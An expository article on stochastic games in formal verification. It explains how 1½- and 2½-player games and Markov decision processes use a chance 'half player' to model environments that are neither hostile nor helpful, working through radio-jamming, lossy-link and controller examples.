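# Why 1½-player and 2½-player games are used to model environments that are neither fully adversarial nor cooperative

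## What a half player is and why it is needed

In game theory and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves systems correct), a 1½-player game models one decision-maker in an environment governed by chance. A 2½-player game adds an opponent. The half player is a chance process, which moves according to fixed, known probabilities and has no goal. Mathematicians have studied such games since the 1950s, and computer scientists use them to check or construct programs, robots and protocols that have to work in an environment nobody fully controls.

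A radio example shows what the half player is for. A sender has one message and two channels, A and B, and a second party jams one of the channels. Jamming makes a channel less reliable but doesn't block it completely, and even an unjammed channel can lose the message. The message gets through with the following probabilities.

| | Second party jams A | Second party jams B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
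| Sender uses B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The sender's best chance of getting the message through depends on what the second party is. A helper would jam B and leave A open, so the message would arrive on A with probability 0.9. An enemy who sees the sender's choice before acting would jam the chosen channel. The message would then arrive with probability 0.3 on A or 0.2 on B, so the sender would pick A. If the second party is instead a broken transmitter that drowns out A half the time and B half the time, whatever the sender does, channel A delivers the message with probability ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6 and channel B with probability 0.4. The sender again picks A.

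A broken transmitter has no stake in whether a message gets through, so a model that treats it as hostile or helpful gives the wrong success rate. An engineer who assumed it was hostile would expect half the real rate, and one who assumed it was helpful would expect one and a half times the real rate. People therefore use 1½-player games to model environments that have no stake in the outcome, and 2½-player games when one part of the environment is hostile and the rest has no stake.

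The figure of 0.6 is an average weighted by the odds that the transmitter drowns out A, and it lies midway between 0.3 and 0.9 because those odds are even. If the transmitter drowned out A only one time in ten, A would deliver with probability 0.84. If it drowned out A nine times in ten, A would deliver with probability 0.36 and B with 0.56, so the sender should switch to B. The model therefore needs the odds as an input, and someone has to know them, or at least the range in which they lie.

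### Noise, faults and traffic

Much of what goes wrong for a machine resembles the broken transmitter. Static does not get worse because the message is important, and a disk does not fail because the timing would do the most harm. In *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2012) give this as the reason for adding probabilities to games, which they say are useful for modelling "uncertain behavior that is not strictly adversarial". They make this remark in the introduction and do not argue for it at length. Whether a given source of trouble has stable odds is an empirical question.

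Hahn, Schewe and colleagues, in *A Simple Algorithm for Solving Qualitative Probabilistic Parity Games*, divide the environment more finely. The designer controls some steps. Others are hostile, such as an attacker's moves, or must be treated as hostile because nobody knows what causes them. The random steps stand for unknown behaviour that is "neutral to our goals". In their example, two robots take turns moving on a tiled floor. A robot can move one tile forward or try for two, which works half the time and otherwise moves it one tile. The designer controls one robot and has to reach certain zones whatever the other robot does. The other robot is a full player, while the half player is the uncertain double step, which affects both robots alike.

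A controller can be too cautious if it treats everything in its environment as hostile, as a toy problem from Randour's *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) shows. A robot lawnmower must keep cutting the grass indefinitely without running out of energy, and its actions must take less than 10 time units on average. In sunshine it can mow slowly, which takes 10 units, or fast, which takes 2 but may wake a cat. If the cat attacks, the mower returns to its base for repairs and loses 40 units. Randour models the weather and the cat as an opponent and derives a controller that meets every requirement. The controller never mows fast, because the opponent could send the cat out every time. A real cat would attack less often. If it attacked on one fast run in twenty, a fast run would take about 4 units on average, leaving fuel and battery aside.

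Traffic is a harder case, as an example in the same paper shows. Someone deciding whether to buy a car or a yearly train pass cares about the average journey to work, and can reasonably treat weather, jams and train delays as random, with odds taken from data. On the morning of a very important meeting, the same person wants a route that cannot make them late, even if it is slower on average, and Randour models that morning as a game against a hostile environment. The traffic is no different that morning, but the traveller will accept less risk, and the imaginary opponent represents that. The choice between a random and a hostile environment therefore depends partly on the environment and partly on the question being asked.

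### The parts of a game on a graph

A graph here is a set of points connected by arrows. Each point is a state of the game, which describes the whole situation at one moment. A play starts in some state and follows the arrows from state to state. In the usual setting, a play is an infinite sequence of states, and a game that is over repeats its last state forever.

In a turn-based game, at most one player has a choice in each state. Chatterjee and Henzinger divide the states S of such a game into three groups. Player 1 chooses which arrow to follow from the states in S₁, and player 2 chooses from the states in S₂. In the probabilistic states, S_P, neither player chooses, and a fixed probability distribution over the outgoing arrows determines the next state. Formally, a 2½-player game graph consists of a finite graph (S, E), the partition of S into S₁, S₂ and S_P, and a function δ that assigns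 to each state in S_P a distribution over its successors.

The radio example needs nine states. The start is a player-1 state with two arrows, one for each channel. Each arrow leads to a player-2 state, in which the second party picks the channel to jam. The two choices together lead to one of four probabilistic states, one for each cell of the table. Each probabilistic state leads to "delivered" with the probability in its cell and to "lost" with the remaining probability.

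Drawn like this, the three answers come from one graph, and only the ownership of the two middle states changes:

- If they belong to a hostile player 2, the game is a 2½-player game and the sender gets 0.3.
- If they are probabilistic, with odds of one half each, the game is a 1½-player game and the sender gets 0.6.
- If they belong in effect to the sender, because the second party helps, the game is again a 1½-player game and the sender gets 0.9.

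*Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) defines this cooperative reading for any 2½-player game. Under the adversarial reading, player 1 needs a strategy that works against *every* strategy of player 2, while under the cooperative reading it needs one that works with *some* strategy of player 2. The two readings give a lower and an upper bound, so whatever the second party does, a well-prepared sender gets at least 0.3 and at most 0.9.

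Without chance, either the enemy or the sender would have to control the four delivery states. If the enemy controlled them, every message would be lost, and the radio would never work in the analysis. If the sender controlled them, the radio would never fail. A model without a half player can't represent anything in between, because a player with a goal must control every uncertain step.

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or a probability for each possible move, after every history of play. It uses the history because a player may need to remember earlier events, as the lawnmower's controller does when it tracks its battery and fuel. A player's objective is the set of plays that count as wins for that player. The sender's objective contains every play that reaches "delivered", and the lawnmower's requires, among other things, that the grass-cutting state recur infinitely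 often.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, this means player 2 wins exactly the plays that player 1 loses, so their probabilities of winning add up to 1 for any pair of strategies.

The value of a state is the best probability of winning that player 1 can guarantee from there, or approach, against every strategy of player 2. In symbols,

v(s) = sup_σ inf_π Pr_s(σ, π),

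where σ ranges over the strategies of player 1, π over those of player 2, and Pr_s(σ, π) is the probability that player 1's objective comes true when play starts in state s. Read from the inside out: for each strategy σ, find the worst that player 2 can do to it, then take the σ whose worst case is best. For the sender facing a jammer who sees the channel, the value is 0.3. The words "or approach" cover games in which player 1 can get as close as it likes to the value without any single strategy reaching it. That can happen when both players move at the same moment. Where the objective is a payoff such as money or time, the expected payoff takes the place of the probability.

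### How the count works

Each decision-maker counts as one, and chance, if there is any, adds a half.

| Name | Who moves | Also known as |
|---|---|---|
| 1-player game | Player 1 | Transition system, or simply a graph |
| 1½-player game | Player 1 and chance | Markov decision process (MDP) |
| 2-player game | Players 1 and 2 | Turn-based deterministic game |
| 2½-player game | Players 1 and 2 and chance | Turn-based stochastic game |

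The other models in the table are special cases of the 2½-player game in the last row. A 2½-player game becomes a 2-player game without its probabilistic states, and an MDP without player 2's states. For this reason, *Perfect Information Stochastic Mean Payoff Parity Games* treats 2½-player games as the theoretical basis for building processes that are both reactive (they keep responding to an environment) and stochastic.

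Usage varies a little. In Svoreňová and colleagues' version, a player picks an action that leads to a distribution over next states, so there are no separate probabilistic states. The difference is notational, since a modeller can always insert a probabilistic state after each action. *Randomness for Free* (2010) uses "1½-player game" more broadly, for games in which the single player may see only part of the current state, and reserves "MDP" for those in which the player sees all of it. In Chatterjee and Henzinger, as in most work on games with full information, a 1½-player game and an MDP are the same thing.

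### Why chance is only half a player

Game theorists called chance "Nature" before anyone called it a half player. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) introduces Nature as a fictitious player that shuffles three cards, one black and two red. Nature "chooses" a black top card with probability 1/3 and a red one with probability 2/3. It receives no payoff, so the textbook counts only the two people as real players. Hahn and colleagues call the same thing the ½-player, or random player.

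The half player moves like any other player: plays pass through its states, and what happens there can decide who wins. It is called half a player because it has no goal, and so no reason to react to what the others do. Accordingly, the definition of value takes the best over σ and the worst over π, with no third variable for chance. The probabilities in δ are part of the game and are fixed before anyone picks a strategy.

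A full player becomes a half player when it commits to a memoryless strategy, one that depends only on the current state. Chatterjee and Henzinger observe that if player 2 commits in this way, the game becomes an MDP for the other player, and if both commit, it becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no decisions left. For example, if a jammer sets the transmitter to follow a fair coin and never intervenes again, the sender faces a 1½-player game and can count on 0.6.

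A half player keeps the same odds whatever player 1 plans. An opponent may also randomise, and often should, but it chooses its odds and will change them if that helps it. If a hostile jammer that had been tossing a fair coin learned that the sender always uses A, it would switch to always jamming A, and the sender's 0.6 would fall to 0.3. If the odds would change when player 1 changed its plan, they do not come from a half player.

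The test should allow the odds to depend on what player 1 has just done, because that is part of the current state. With A jammed, for example, the message has a 0.3 chance on channel A and 0.6 on channel B. Similarly, a driver's risk of skidding rises with speed. But the odds must not depend on player 1's whole strategy, which includes moves it has yet to make.

The difference between chance and an enemy is clearest when the sender can keep trying. If the sender uses A until the message arrives, and A is jammed every time, each attempt fails with probability 0.7. Ten attempts in a row fail with probability of about 0.03, and all attempts fail forever with probability zero. The sender therefore wins almost surely, which means with probability 1. It does not win surely, which would mean on every possible play, because the endless run of failures is still a path in the graph. If an enemy decides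 each delivery instead, it can choose that path, and the sender never gets through. Against chance, a player who keeps trying almost surely succeeds, provided the odds of success do not shrink.

The "half" is only a label, not a quantity. A system with a dozen independent sources of noise still has one half player, because a single distribution can describe them all. The label also doesn't mean "half hostile", because an agent whose interests partly agree and partly clash with player 1's has a goal, which makes it a full player in a game that is no longer zero-sum.

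A player can also be neutral without known odds. In *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?*, Carayol and Serre (2020) set a program against a "byzantine" environment, which may misbehave in any way, and add Nature as an unpredictable and uncontrollable third player. With ordinary probabilities, questions about such games quickly become undecidable (no algorithm can answer them all) once the graph is infinite or the players have imperfect information. Carayol and Serre therefore drop the probabilities and judge strategies by two other standards, one based on counting and one on topology. Their Nature fills the half player's role without probabilities, which suggests that the role matters more to the idea than the probabilities do. As nearly everyone uses the terms, however, 1½- and 2½-player games include probabilities by definition.

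### Where the games and the name came from

These games predate the term "half player". Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In his version, as described in Etessami's *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, both players choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. At about the same time, Richard Bellman and others were working on the single-player case, also called games against nature. They had practical uses in mind, and people have since applied these models to scheduling road repairs and replacing bus engines, where the surroundings are uncertain but no opponent is trying to win.

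Christos Papadimitriou introduced the random opponent to the theory of computation in "Games against nature" (1985). *Games and Complexity* (1998) describes a game in which one player claims that a statement is true, a second player disputes it, and a referee decides. Papadimitriou replaced the second player with one that only tosses fair coins. The first player's best chance of winning must be at least 1/2 if the claim is true and below 1/2 if it is false. Such games can settle exactly the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, a class known as PSPACE.

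Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, usually cited to 1992, include both an opponent and chance, and the players take turns. In *Simple Stochastic Games*, Auger (2013) dates them to 1989 and counts "2 1/2 players". Auger describes a pebble that moves over a graph with three types of vertex. MAX moves the pebble from one type, MIN moves it from another, and a coin toss moves it from the third. MAX wants the pebble to reach a vertex labelled 1, and MIN wants to prevent that.

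The outcome of Condon's games depends only on whether a target is reached. *Simple stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2003) kept the turns and coin tosses but allowed parity objectives, which can express requirements on endless behaviour, such as that the lawnmower must keep cutting. It also gave an efficient way to find the states from which a player can win with probability 1. *Quantitative stochastic parity games* (Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger, 2004) then studied the value of each state.

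It is uncertain who first used the fraction. These two papers are the natural candidates, but their abstracts don't use it. The 2003 abstract by Chatterjee and colleagues describes "two-player games with turn-based probabilistic transitions", and the 2004 abstract calls the MDP a "one-player" game, with no half added for chance. The notation was evidently familiar by 2010, since *Randomness for Free* mentions "2½-player games" as an existing name. It never became universal; Etessami teaches the same models as Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games, and numbers Nature as player 0.

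## One player and chance

A 1½-player game, or Markov decision process, alternates between a choice and a random draw. The player picks one of the actions available in the current state, and chance then draws the next state. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski (2009), in *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems*, build the definition from these parts:

- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set Act of actions, of which at least one is available in each state s (Act(s) stands for the available ones);
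- a function δ, where δ(s, α, t) is the probability that action α, taken in state s, leads to state t.

For each state and available action, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. These distributions replace the separate probabilistic states in the radio graph. Once the player fixes a strategy, every objective has a definite probability of being met.

### The best chance of reaching a target

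Suppose the player wants to reach a set B of target states, and let x_s be the highest probability of doing so from state s. These numbers satisfy three conditions:

- x_s = 1 if s is in B;
- x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to B;
- x_s = max over α in Act(s) of Σ_t δ(s, α, t) · x_t in every other state.

The last line is the optimality equation, also called the Bellman equation. If the player takes action α now and plays as well as possible afterwards, chance moves the game to t with probability δ(s, α, t), and from there the player succeeds with probability x_t. The sum is the player's probability of success after choosing α, so the player should choose the action with the largest sum. The three conditions have exactly one solution. Without the second condition, a state in which the player can only wait would give the equation x = x, which any number solves, although the true probability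 is 0.

An example in Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, shows the equation at work. A system has to finish a task and can use a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one finishes the task with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one finishes the task or fails for good, with probability 0.5 each. From the start, then,

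x = max{0.3 + 0.6x, 0.5}.

One safe try followed by a risky one succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 from using the risky procedure immediately. The safe procedure is therefore best, so x = 0.3 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.75.

The best strategy here is to use the safe procedure every time. It involves no coin tosses and no memory, and some strategy of this kind is always optimal for reaching a target in a finite MDP. Tossing a coin between two actions gives the player an average of their success rates, which can't exceed the higher rate. Memory doesn't help either, because a system that has returned to the start ten times faces the same actions, odds and target as one that has just begun, so the same action is still best. The player therefore needs only a list with one action for each state. There are finitely many such lists, so one of them attains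 the best probability.

When actions tie for the highest value, choosing the wrong one can keep the system from ever finishing. Suppose the system could also wait at the start. Waiting once does no harm, because the system can still use the safe procedure afterwards. Waiting therefore also has a value of 0.75 in the equation and ties with the safe procedure, but a system that waits every time never finishes. Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem when they compute a best strategy step by step, by replacing a recorded action only if the new one strictly raises the probability.

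The same simple strategies suffice for some other objectives. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, proves it for discounted payoffs, in which each step's reward counts for a fraction β of the reward one step earlier. The optimality equation then includes the reward r(s, α):

w(s) = max over α in Act(s) of (1 − β) · r(s, α) + β · Σ_t δ(s, α, t) · w(t).

Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at w multiplies the largest gap between them by at most β. Repeating this therefore brings all guesses towards a single solution, and the actions that attain the maximum form an optimal strategy. Neyman credits this result to David Blackwell and proves a similar one for long-run averages.

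Some objectives require a strategy with memory. A robot that has to visit two rooms off the same corridor must remember which one it has already visited, because it returns to the same corridor before choosing the second room. The modeller can remove the need for separate memory by including the list of visited rooms in the state.

### A link that drops one message in ten

A sender transmits a message over an unreliable link and repeats it until it arrives. Each attempt fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability x of eventual delivery satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.1x, so x = 1. An endless run of losses is possible but has probability zero.

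The model also gives the average number of attempts, E, needed to deliver a message. The sender always makes one attempt, and with probability 0.1 it is then back where it started, so E = 1 + 0.1E and E = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The message arrives within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, above the minimum of 0.98 that Baier, Größer and Ciesinski mention as a natural requirement for such a protocol.

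A hostile link can drop every message, so the guaranteed probability of delivery is 0 for every retry plan. Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen, in *Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties*, call a model with unrestricted losses "too pessimistic" for questions about whether something good eventually happens. It is still useful for checking that something bad never happens, since a protocol that avoids an error under all possible losses also avoids it under likely ones. The classical remedy is a fairness assumption, which rules out endless losses without using probabilities but doesn't give figures like 1.11 or 0.999.

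Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen make message losses random and leave the communicating processes' choices open. Their channels can hold any number of messages, so the MDP has infinitely many states, and a strategy's memory can matter in ways that it does not in a finite MDP. For example, no algorithm can always decide whether some strategy gives a positive probability of returning to a chosen part of the program infinitely often, though one exists if strategies may use only finite memory.

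### When the environment is the player

So far the player has been the system, and the designer has been looking for a good strategy. In verification, the designer has already written the program and wants to know how it performs in the worst case. The program's behaviour is fixed, including the probabilities of any coin tosses it makes. The MDP's one player is now the environment, which chooses what other components do, which user input arrives, or which of several processes runs next.

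*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, describes the model that Vardi used in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985) as having randomising and nondeterministic states. The next state is chosen at random from a randomising state, and by a scheduler, which may take the whole history into account, from a nondeterministic one. A program is correct if it meets its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (1985) already took this worst-case view, analysing the lowest probability that concurrent processes reach a goal under a fair schedule.

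Chance can protect a process against a hostile scheduler. In an example from Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. If both are waiting, an arbiter tosses a fair coin to decide which goes first. The scheduler decides when each process makes a request. At worst, each time a waiting process loses, the scheduler brings the other process back for another toss. The waiting process loses n tosses in a row with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it almost surely gets its turn. If a fixed rule always favoured the other process, the scheduler could keep the first one waiting forever.

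A designer who does not know how fast the processors will run can use a worst-case analysis, which covers every possible order of steps, without assuming that the real scheduler is malicious. Another reason to leave choices open, according to Forejt and colleagues, is that some parts of a system are too complex to model in detail. They call whatever makes the open choices the "adversary", even when they are looking for the best case.

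The lossy link can be turned into a problem of this kind. Suppose a fixed controller sends a message up to three times and then gives up. Before each attempt, the environment sets the loss rate to 0.1 or 0.4. Let y_n be the lowest probability of delivery with n attempts left. Then y₀ = 0 and

y_n = min{0.9 + 0.1 · y_{n−1}, 0.6 + 0.4 · y_{n−1}}.

This is the optimality equation with a minimum in place of the maximum.

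| Attempts left | Lowest probability of delivery | Highest probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

The environment does the most harm by choosing a loss probability of 0.4 every time, so the message arrives with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If it chose 0.4 for only two of the three attempts and 0.1 for the other, the message would arrive with probability 0.984. The probability of arrival stays between 0.936 and 0.999 however the environment chooses, even if its choices follow no stable odds or depend on earlier losses.

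The requirement of 0.98 within three attempts therefore no longer holds in the worst case. Four attempts would give 0.974, which is still too low, but five would give 0.990. The designer can work this out without knowing how often conditions are bad.

### Why this is a zero-sum problem

Only the environment makes choices in this example, but the problem is still zero-sum. The controller succeeds if the message arrives and the environment succeeds if it doesn't, so their probabilities of success add up to 1 whatever the environment does.

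*Randomness for Free* builds this into the definition by treating a 1½-player game as a two-player game in which one player has only a single action. If player 2 has only one strategy, the value sup_σ inf_π Pr_s(σ, π) becomes sup_σ Pr_s(σ), the highest probability player 1 can achieve against chance. If player 1 has only one strategy, it becomes inf_π Pr_s(π), the lowest probability player 2 can force. The value 0.936 is of this second kind. The value 0.999 assumes that the environment helps the message arrive, which is the cooperative reading.

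Analysts can therefore use one MDP to answer two questions, depending on who makes the choices. In the task example, a designer who chooses the procedure can finish with probability 0.75. If somebody else chooses, the designer can count on a probability of only 0.5, because a hostile chooser would take the risky procedure at once. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard queries to verification software as checks on whether a probability passes a threshold for every strategy or for at least one.

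An MDP cannot be used to find the sender's best choice and the environment's worst case at the same time. If the sender chose a channel and the environment chose the loss rate, maximizing over both choices would assume that the environment helps the sender, and minimizing over both would assume that the sender sabotages its own message. A model in which both sides make choices therefore needs a second player.

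### What the model takes for granted

As in the radio example, someone has to supply the probabilities, or at least the range in which they lie. In an MDP, they can depend only on the current state and action, but real links often lose several messages in a row. Suppose the first attempt fails with probability 0.1, but an attempt straight after a loss fails with probability 0.5. Three attempts then all fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the message arrives with probability 0.975, compared with 0.999 if losses were independent, and the link misses the 0.98 requirement. The modeller can represent this by splitting the waiting state into one for a fresh message and one for a message that the link has just dropped. Many kinds of dependence on the past fit into an MDP this way, but the number of states grows with the amount of history they have to record.

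Finally, the odds must not change in response to the player's strategy, because a half player's odds are fixed. Each real environment has to be checked separately against these conditions.

### When the player cannot see the state

The optimality equation also assumes that the player always knows the current state. If the player doesn't, the equation can give too high a winning probability, as in the Monty Hall problem, which Baier, Größer and Ciesinski model as an MDP. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a goat behind it, and the contestant may then keep the first door or switch. In the MDP, the state after the first pick records whether the car is behind the chosen door. The equation therefore gives a winning probability of 1, because the player can keep the door if the car is there and switch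 if it isn't. A real contestant doesn't know where the car is, so they have to act the same way in both situations, and they win with probability 2/3 by always switching or 1/3 by always keeping.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) rules out such strategies. After each action, the player receives an observation that may reveal only part of the new state, and its strategy can depend only on past actions and observations. Baier, Größer and Ciesinski consider this the right model for a controller that is one of several agents, because the controller rarely knows what the other agents have done.

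The player can track a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose a link has a fixed loss rate of either 0.1 or 0.4, and the sender considers the two equally likely. After one loss, the probability that the loss rate is 0.4 rises to 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. After two losses it is 0.16/(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.94, and the sender might do better to try another link. *Randomness for Free* proves that the player still gains nothing by choosing actions at random. But memory now matters, because the belief depends on what the player has seen so far.

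Hidden states make the problem much harder. In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recall that an efficient algorithm can compute the best probability of reaching a target in an ordinary MDP, but no algorithm can compute it, or even approximate it to within 1/3, in every POMDP. An algorithm can still decide whether some strategy reaches the target with probability 1.

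Fijalkow and colleagues show that approximation to any desired precision is possible in POMDPs where the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once a player learns the state of such a POMDP, the player never loses track of it. This class includes the link with a fixed but unknown loss rate, but not a link whose loss rate drifts at random in a way the sender cannot see.

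## Two players and chance, moving in turn

A turn-based 2½-player game adds a second player to an MDP. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) describes a model of a self-driving car as such a game. The car chooses its route and how it reacts to pedestrians, obstacles and traffic jams. Chance determines whether these hazards appear, with probabilities taken from road statistics, and the model treats the hazards themselves as adversaries.

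### The value equations

Suppose player 1 wants to reach a target state and player 2 wants to prevent it. The values v(s) then satisfy these equations, in which E(s) is the set of states that the arrows from s lead to:

- v(s) = 1 if s is a target state;
- v(s) = max over t in E(s) of v(t) if player 1 moves in s;
- v(s) = min over t in E(s) of v(t) if player 2 moves in s;
- v(s) = Σ_t δ(s)(t) · v(t) if chance moves in s.

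Player 1 moves to the successor with the highest value and player 2 to the one with the lowest. At a chance state, the successor is random regardless of its value, so the state's value is the average over its successors.

With two opponents, the equations can have several solutions. Suppose player 1 can either take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 0.5 or pass the move to player 2, who can pass it back or go to the target. Player 2 will always pass it back, so player 1 eventually has to gamble, and the value is 0.5. The equations reduce to x = max{0.5, x}, which is true for every number from 0.5 to 1, and the value is always the smallest solution.

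Value iteration approaches the smallest solution from below. It starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. After n rounds, the number at each state is the best probability with which player 1 can reach the target within n moves. The numbers never fall, and they tend towards the values. Software usually stops when another round changes them very little. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, a doctoral thesis on software for such games, Šimaitis (2013) warns that this test doesn't guarantee a correct result, because many small changes can still add up to a large one.

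### Why the game has a value

The definition of value lets player 2 respond to player 1's strategy. Player 1 might hope to do better if player 2 had to commit to a strategy first, but the order makes no difference:

sup_σ inf_π Pr_s(σ, π) = inf_π sup_σ Pr_s(σ, π).

When player 1 wants to reach a target, this follows from two observations about v, the limit of value iteration.

Player 1 can get as close to v(s) as it likes. With n moves left, it can find the best move in every state by working backwards from the last move. Playing these moves guarantees it at least the n-th value computed by value iteration, whatever the opponent does, and these values approach v(s) as n grows.

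Player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more than v(s) by always moving to the successor with the lowest v. These moves leave v unchanged. Player 1's moves can't raise v, because v at a player-1 state equals the highest v among its successors, and chance leaves v unchanged on average. The average of v after any number of moves is therefore at most v(s). Since v is 1 at the target, the probability that the play has reached the target is also at most v(s).

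Game theorists call such a game determined. Chatterjee and Henzinger credit Donald Martin with the general theorem, which covers a very large class of objectives, including the parity objectives discussed below. The two players' values always add up to 1. In a game without chance, one of the players can win surely from any given state, but there may be no sure winner once chance is added. In the radio example, neither the sender nor the jammer can rule out losing, because the message may get through a jammed channel or fail on an open one.

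For a modeller, determinacy means that the worst-case figure doesn't depend on who reveals a plan first. The jammer in the radio example can announce that it will jam whichever channel the sender uses, and knowing this doesn't help the sender.

### Why neither player needs coin tosses or memory

Player 2's strategy in the argument above is a list with one move for each state. Condon proved that in a finite game each player has an optimal strategy of this kind, as Chatterjee and Henzinger recount. As in an MDP, Player 1 must break ties between moves in a way that doesn't postpone reaching the target forever.

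The same is true of parity objectives, which assign every state a number called a priority. Player 1 wins if the largest priority that recurs forever is even. For example, a designer can require a lawnmower to keep cutting by giving the cutting state priority 2 and all other states priority 1. If an alarm must not keep going off, the designer can give the alarm state priority 3. Player 1 then loses if the alarm recurs forever, even if the mower also keeps cutting.

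Zielonka, in *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games*, proves the result by removing one choice at a time. If player 1 can go left or right in some state, Zielonka compares two smaller games, one with only the left move and one with only the right. The better of the two for player 1 has the same value as the full game from every starting state. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by going left on some visits and right on others, and an optimal list for the better smaller game is also optimal for the full game. Repeating this step eventually leaves player 1 with no choices. The game is then an MDP in which only player 2 chooses, and an optimal list exists for such an MDP. Exchanging the players' roles gives the result for player 2.

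Another proof, which Chatterjee and Henzinger outline, groups together all states with the same value. In any group whose value is above zero, player 1 could win almost surely from every state if reaching a chance state that might lead out of the group also counted as a win. Combining the strategies that do this in each group gives an optimal strategy for the original game, so optimal play needs no more memory or randomness than almost-sure winning does. For almost-sure winning, the proof can replace each chance state with a short exchange of moves between the two players, so known results about 2-player games carry over.

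These theorems let a designer store the best controller as a lookup table. They also imply that, for these objectives, an environment that follows a fixed table can do as much harm as one with unlimited memory, so restricting player 2 to fixed tables would not raise the value. This answers a possible objection to worst-case analysis, that no real environment remembers everything and plots against the controller.

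The theorems don't extend to every objective. The robot with two rooms to visit must either have memory or choose at random in the corridor. If chance is its only opponent, random choices can replace memory for every objective in Chatterjee and Henzinger's survey, but the survey gives no such general guarantee against a second player.

Some payoffs require memory even without an opponent. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, a 2013 article by Chen, Forejt and colleagues that shares its title with Šimaitis's thesis, gives the example of a player who earns 1 in each round and can then stop and keep the total, or continue and lose everything with probability 0.1. Continuing eight times and then stopping yields 9 × 0.9⁸, or about 3.87, on average. The best strategy without memory is to stop with probability 1/9 in every round, which yields only about 2.78. The player needs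 to know the running total because continuing puts more at risk as the total grows.

The graph also has to be finite, as it does for an MDP.

### The radio example with retries

Suppose now that the sender may get another attempt. After each failure it can try again with probability ½, and otherwise the message is lost. The second party sees which channel the sender uses before it jams one. Let x be the probability of eventual delivery, just before an attempt. If the two choices give the message a probability p of getting through, the sender's chances are

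p + (1 − p) · ½ · x.

For the four combinations, this comes to 0.3 + 0.35x (send A, jam A), 0.9 + 0.05x (send A, jam B), 0.6 + 0.2x (send B, jam A) and 0.2 + 0.4x (send B, jam B). The equation for x depends on what the second party is.

- **Hostile:** x = max{min{0.3 + 0.35x, 0.9 + 0.05x}, min{0.6 + 0.2x, 0.2 + 0.4x}}. The jammer always jams the channel in use and the sender does best with A, so x = 0.3 + 0.35x and x = 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.
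- **Random, with even odds:** x = max{0.6 + 0.2x, 0.4 + 0.3x}. Channel A is again better, so x = 0.6 + 0.2x and x = 0.75.
- **Helpful:** x = max{0.3 + 0.35x, 0.9 + 0.05x, 0.6 + 0.2x, 0.2 + 0.4x}. The sender uses A and the helper jams B, so x = 0.9 + 0.05x and x = 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

If the hostile jammer had to choose at the same moment as the sender, the value would be about 0.65 instead of 0.46.

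Value iteration gives the probability of delivery within a limited number of attempts.

| Second party | 1 attempt | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.300 | 0.405 | 0.442 | 0.462 |
| Random | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.750 |
| Helpful | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.947 |

Retries narrow the gap between the hostile and the helpful case from 0.6 to less than 0.5. If the sender could retry with probability 0.9, the three values would be about 0.81, 0.94 and 0.99, and if it could always retry, all three would be 1. The harm from a wrong assumption about the second party therefore depends on the rest of the game, and it is greatest when the sender has only one chance.

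As with a single attempt, the hostile and helpful values bound the sender's chance of success with any other kind of second party. A sender who always uses A succeeds with a probability between 0.46 and 0.95, even if the second party jams in a pattern, breaks down halfway through or changes sides.

### When player 2 is neither enemy nor friend

Svoreňová and colleagues use both bounds in a game whose second player stands for missing detail. They study systems with a continuous state, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. At each step a controller chooses an input u, random noise w from a known range is added, and the state changes according to

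x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The aim is to find all the starting states from which some controller can meet a requirement with probability 1, along with the controller itself.

The system has infinitely many states, so Svoreňová and colleagues divide them into finitely many regions and define a game on the regions. Player 1 chooses a set of similar inputs. Player 2 then chooses the system's exact position in the current region, which determines the odds of landing in each region next, and chance draws the next region.

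Player 2 would have infinitely many points to choose from. But the requirement has to hold with probability 1, and whether it does depends only on which regions the system might land in, not on their exact probabilities. The model therefore has Player 2 pick one of finitely many sets of possible next regions, and gives each region in the set the same probability.

A half player could not take over player 2's role here, because the probability that the system is at a particular point in a region depends on the strategy that player 1, the controller, used to steer it there.

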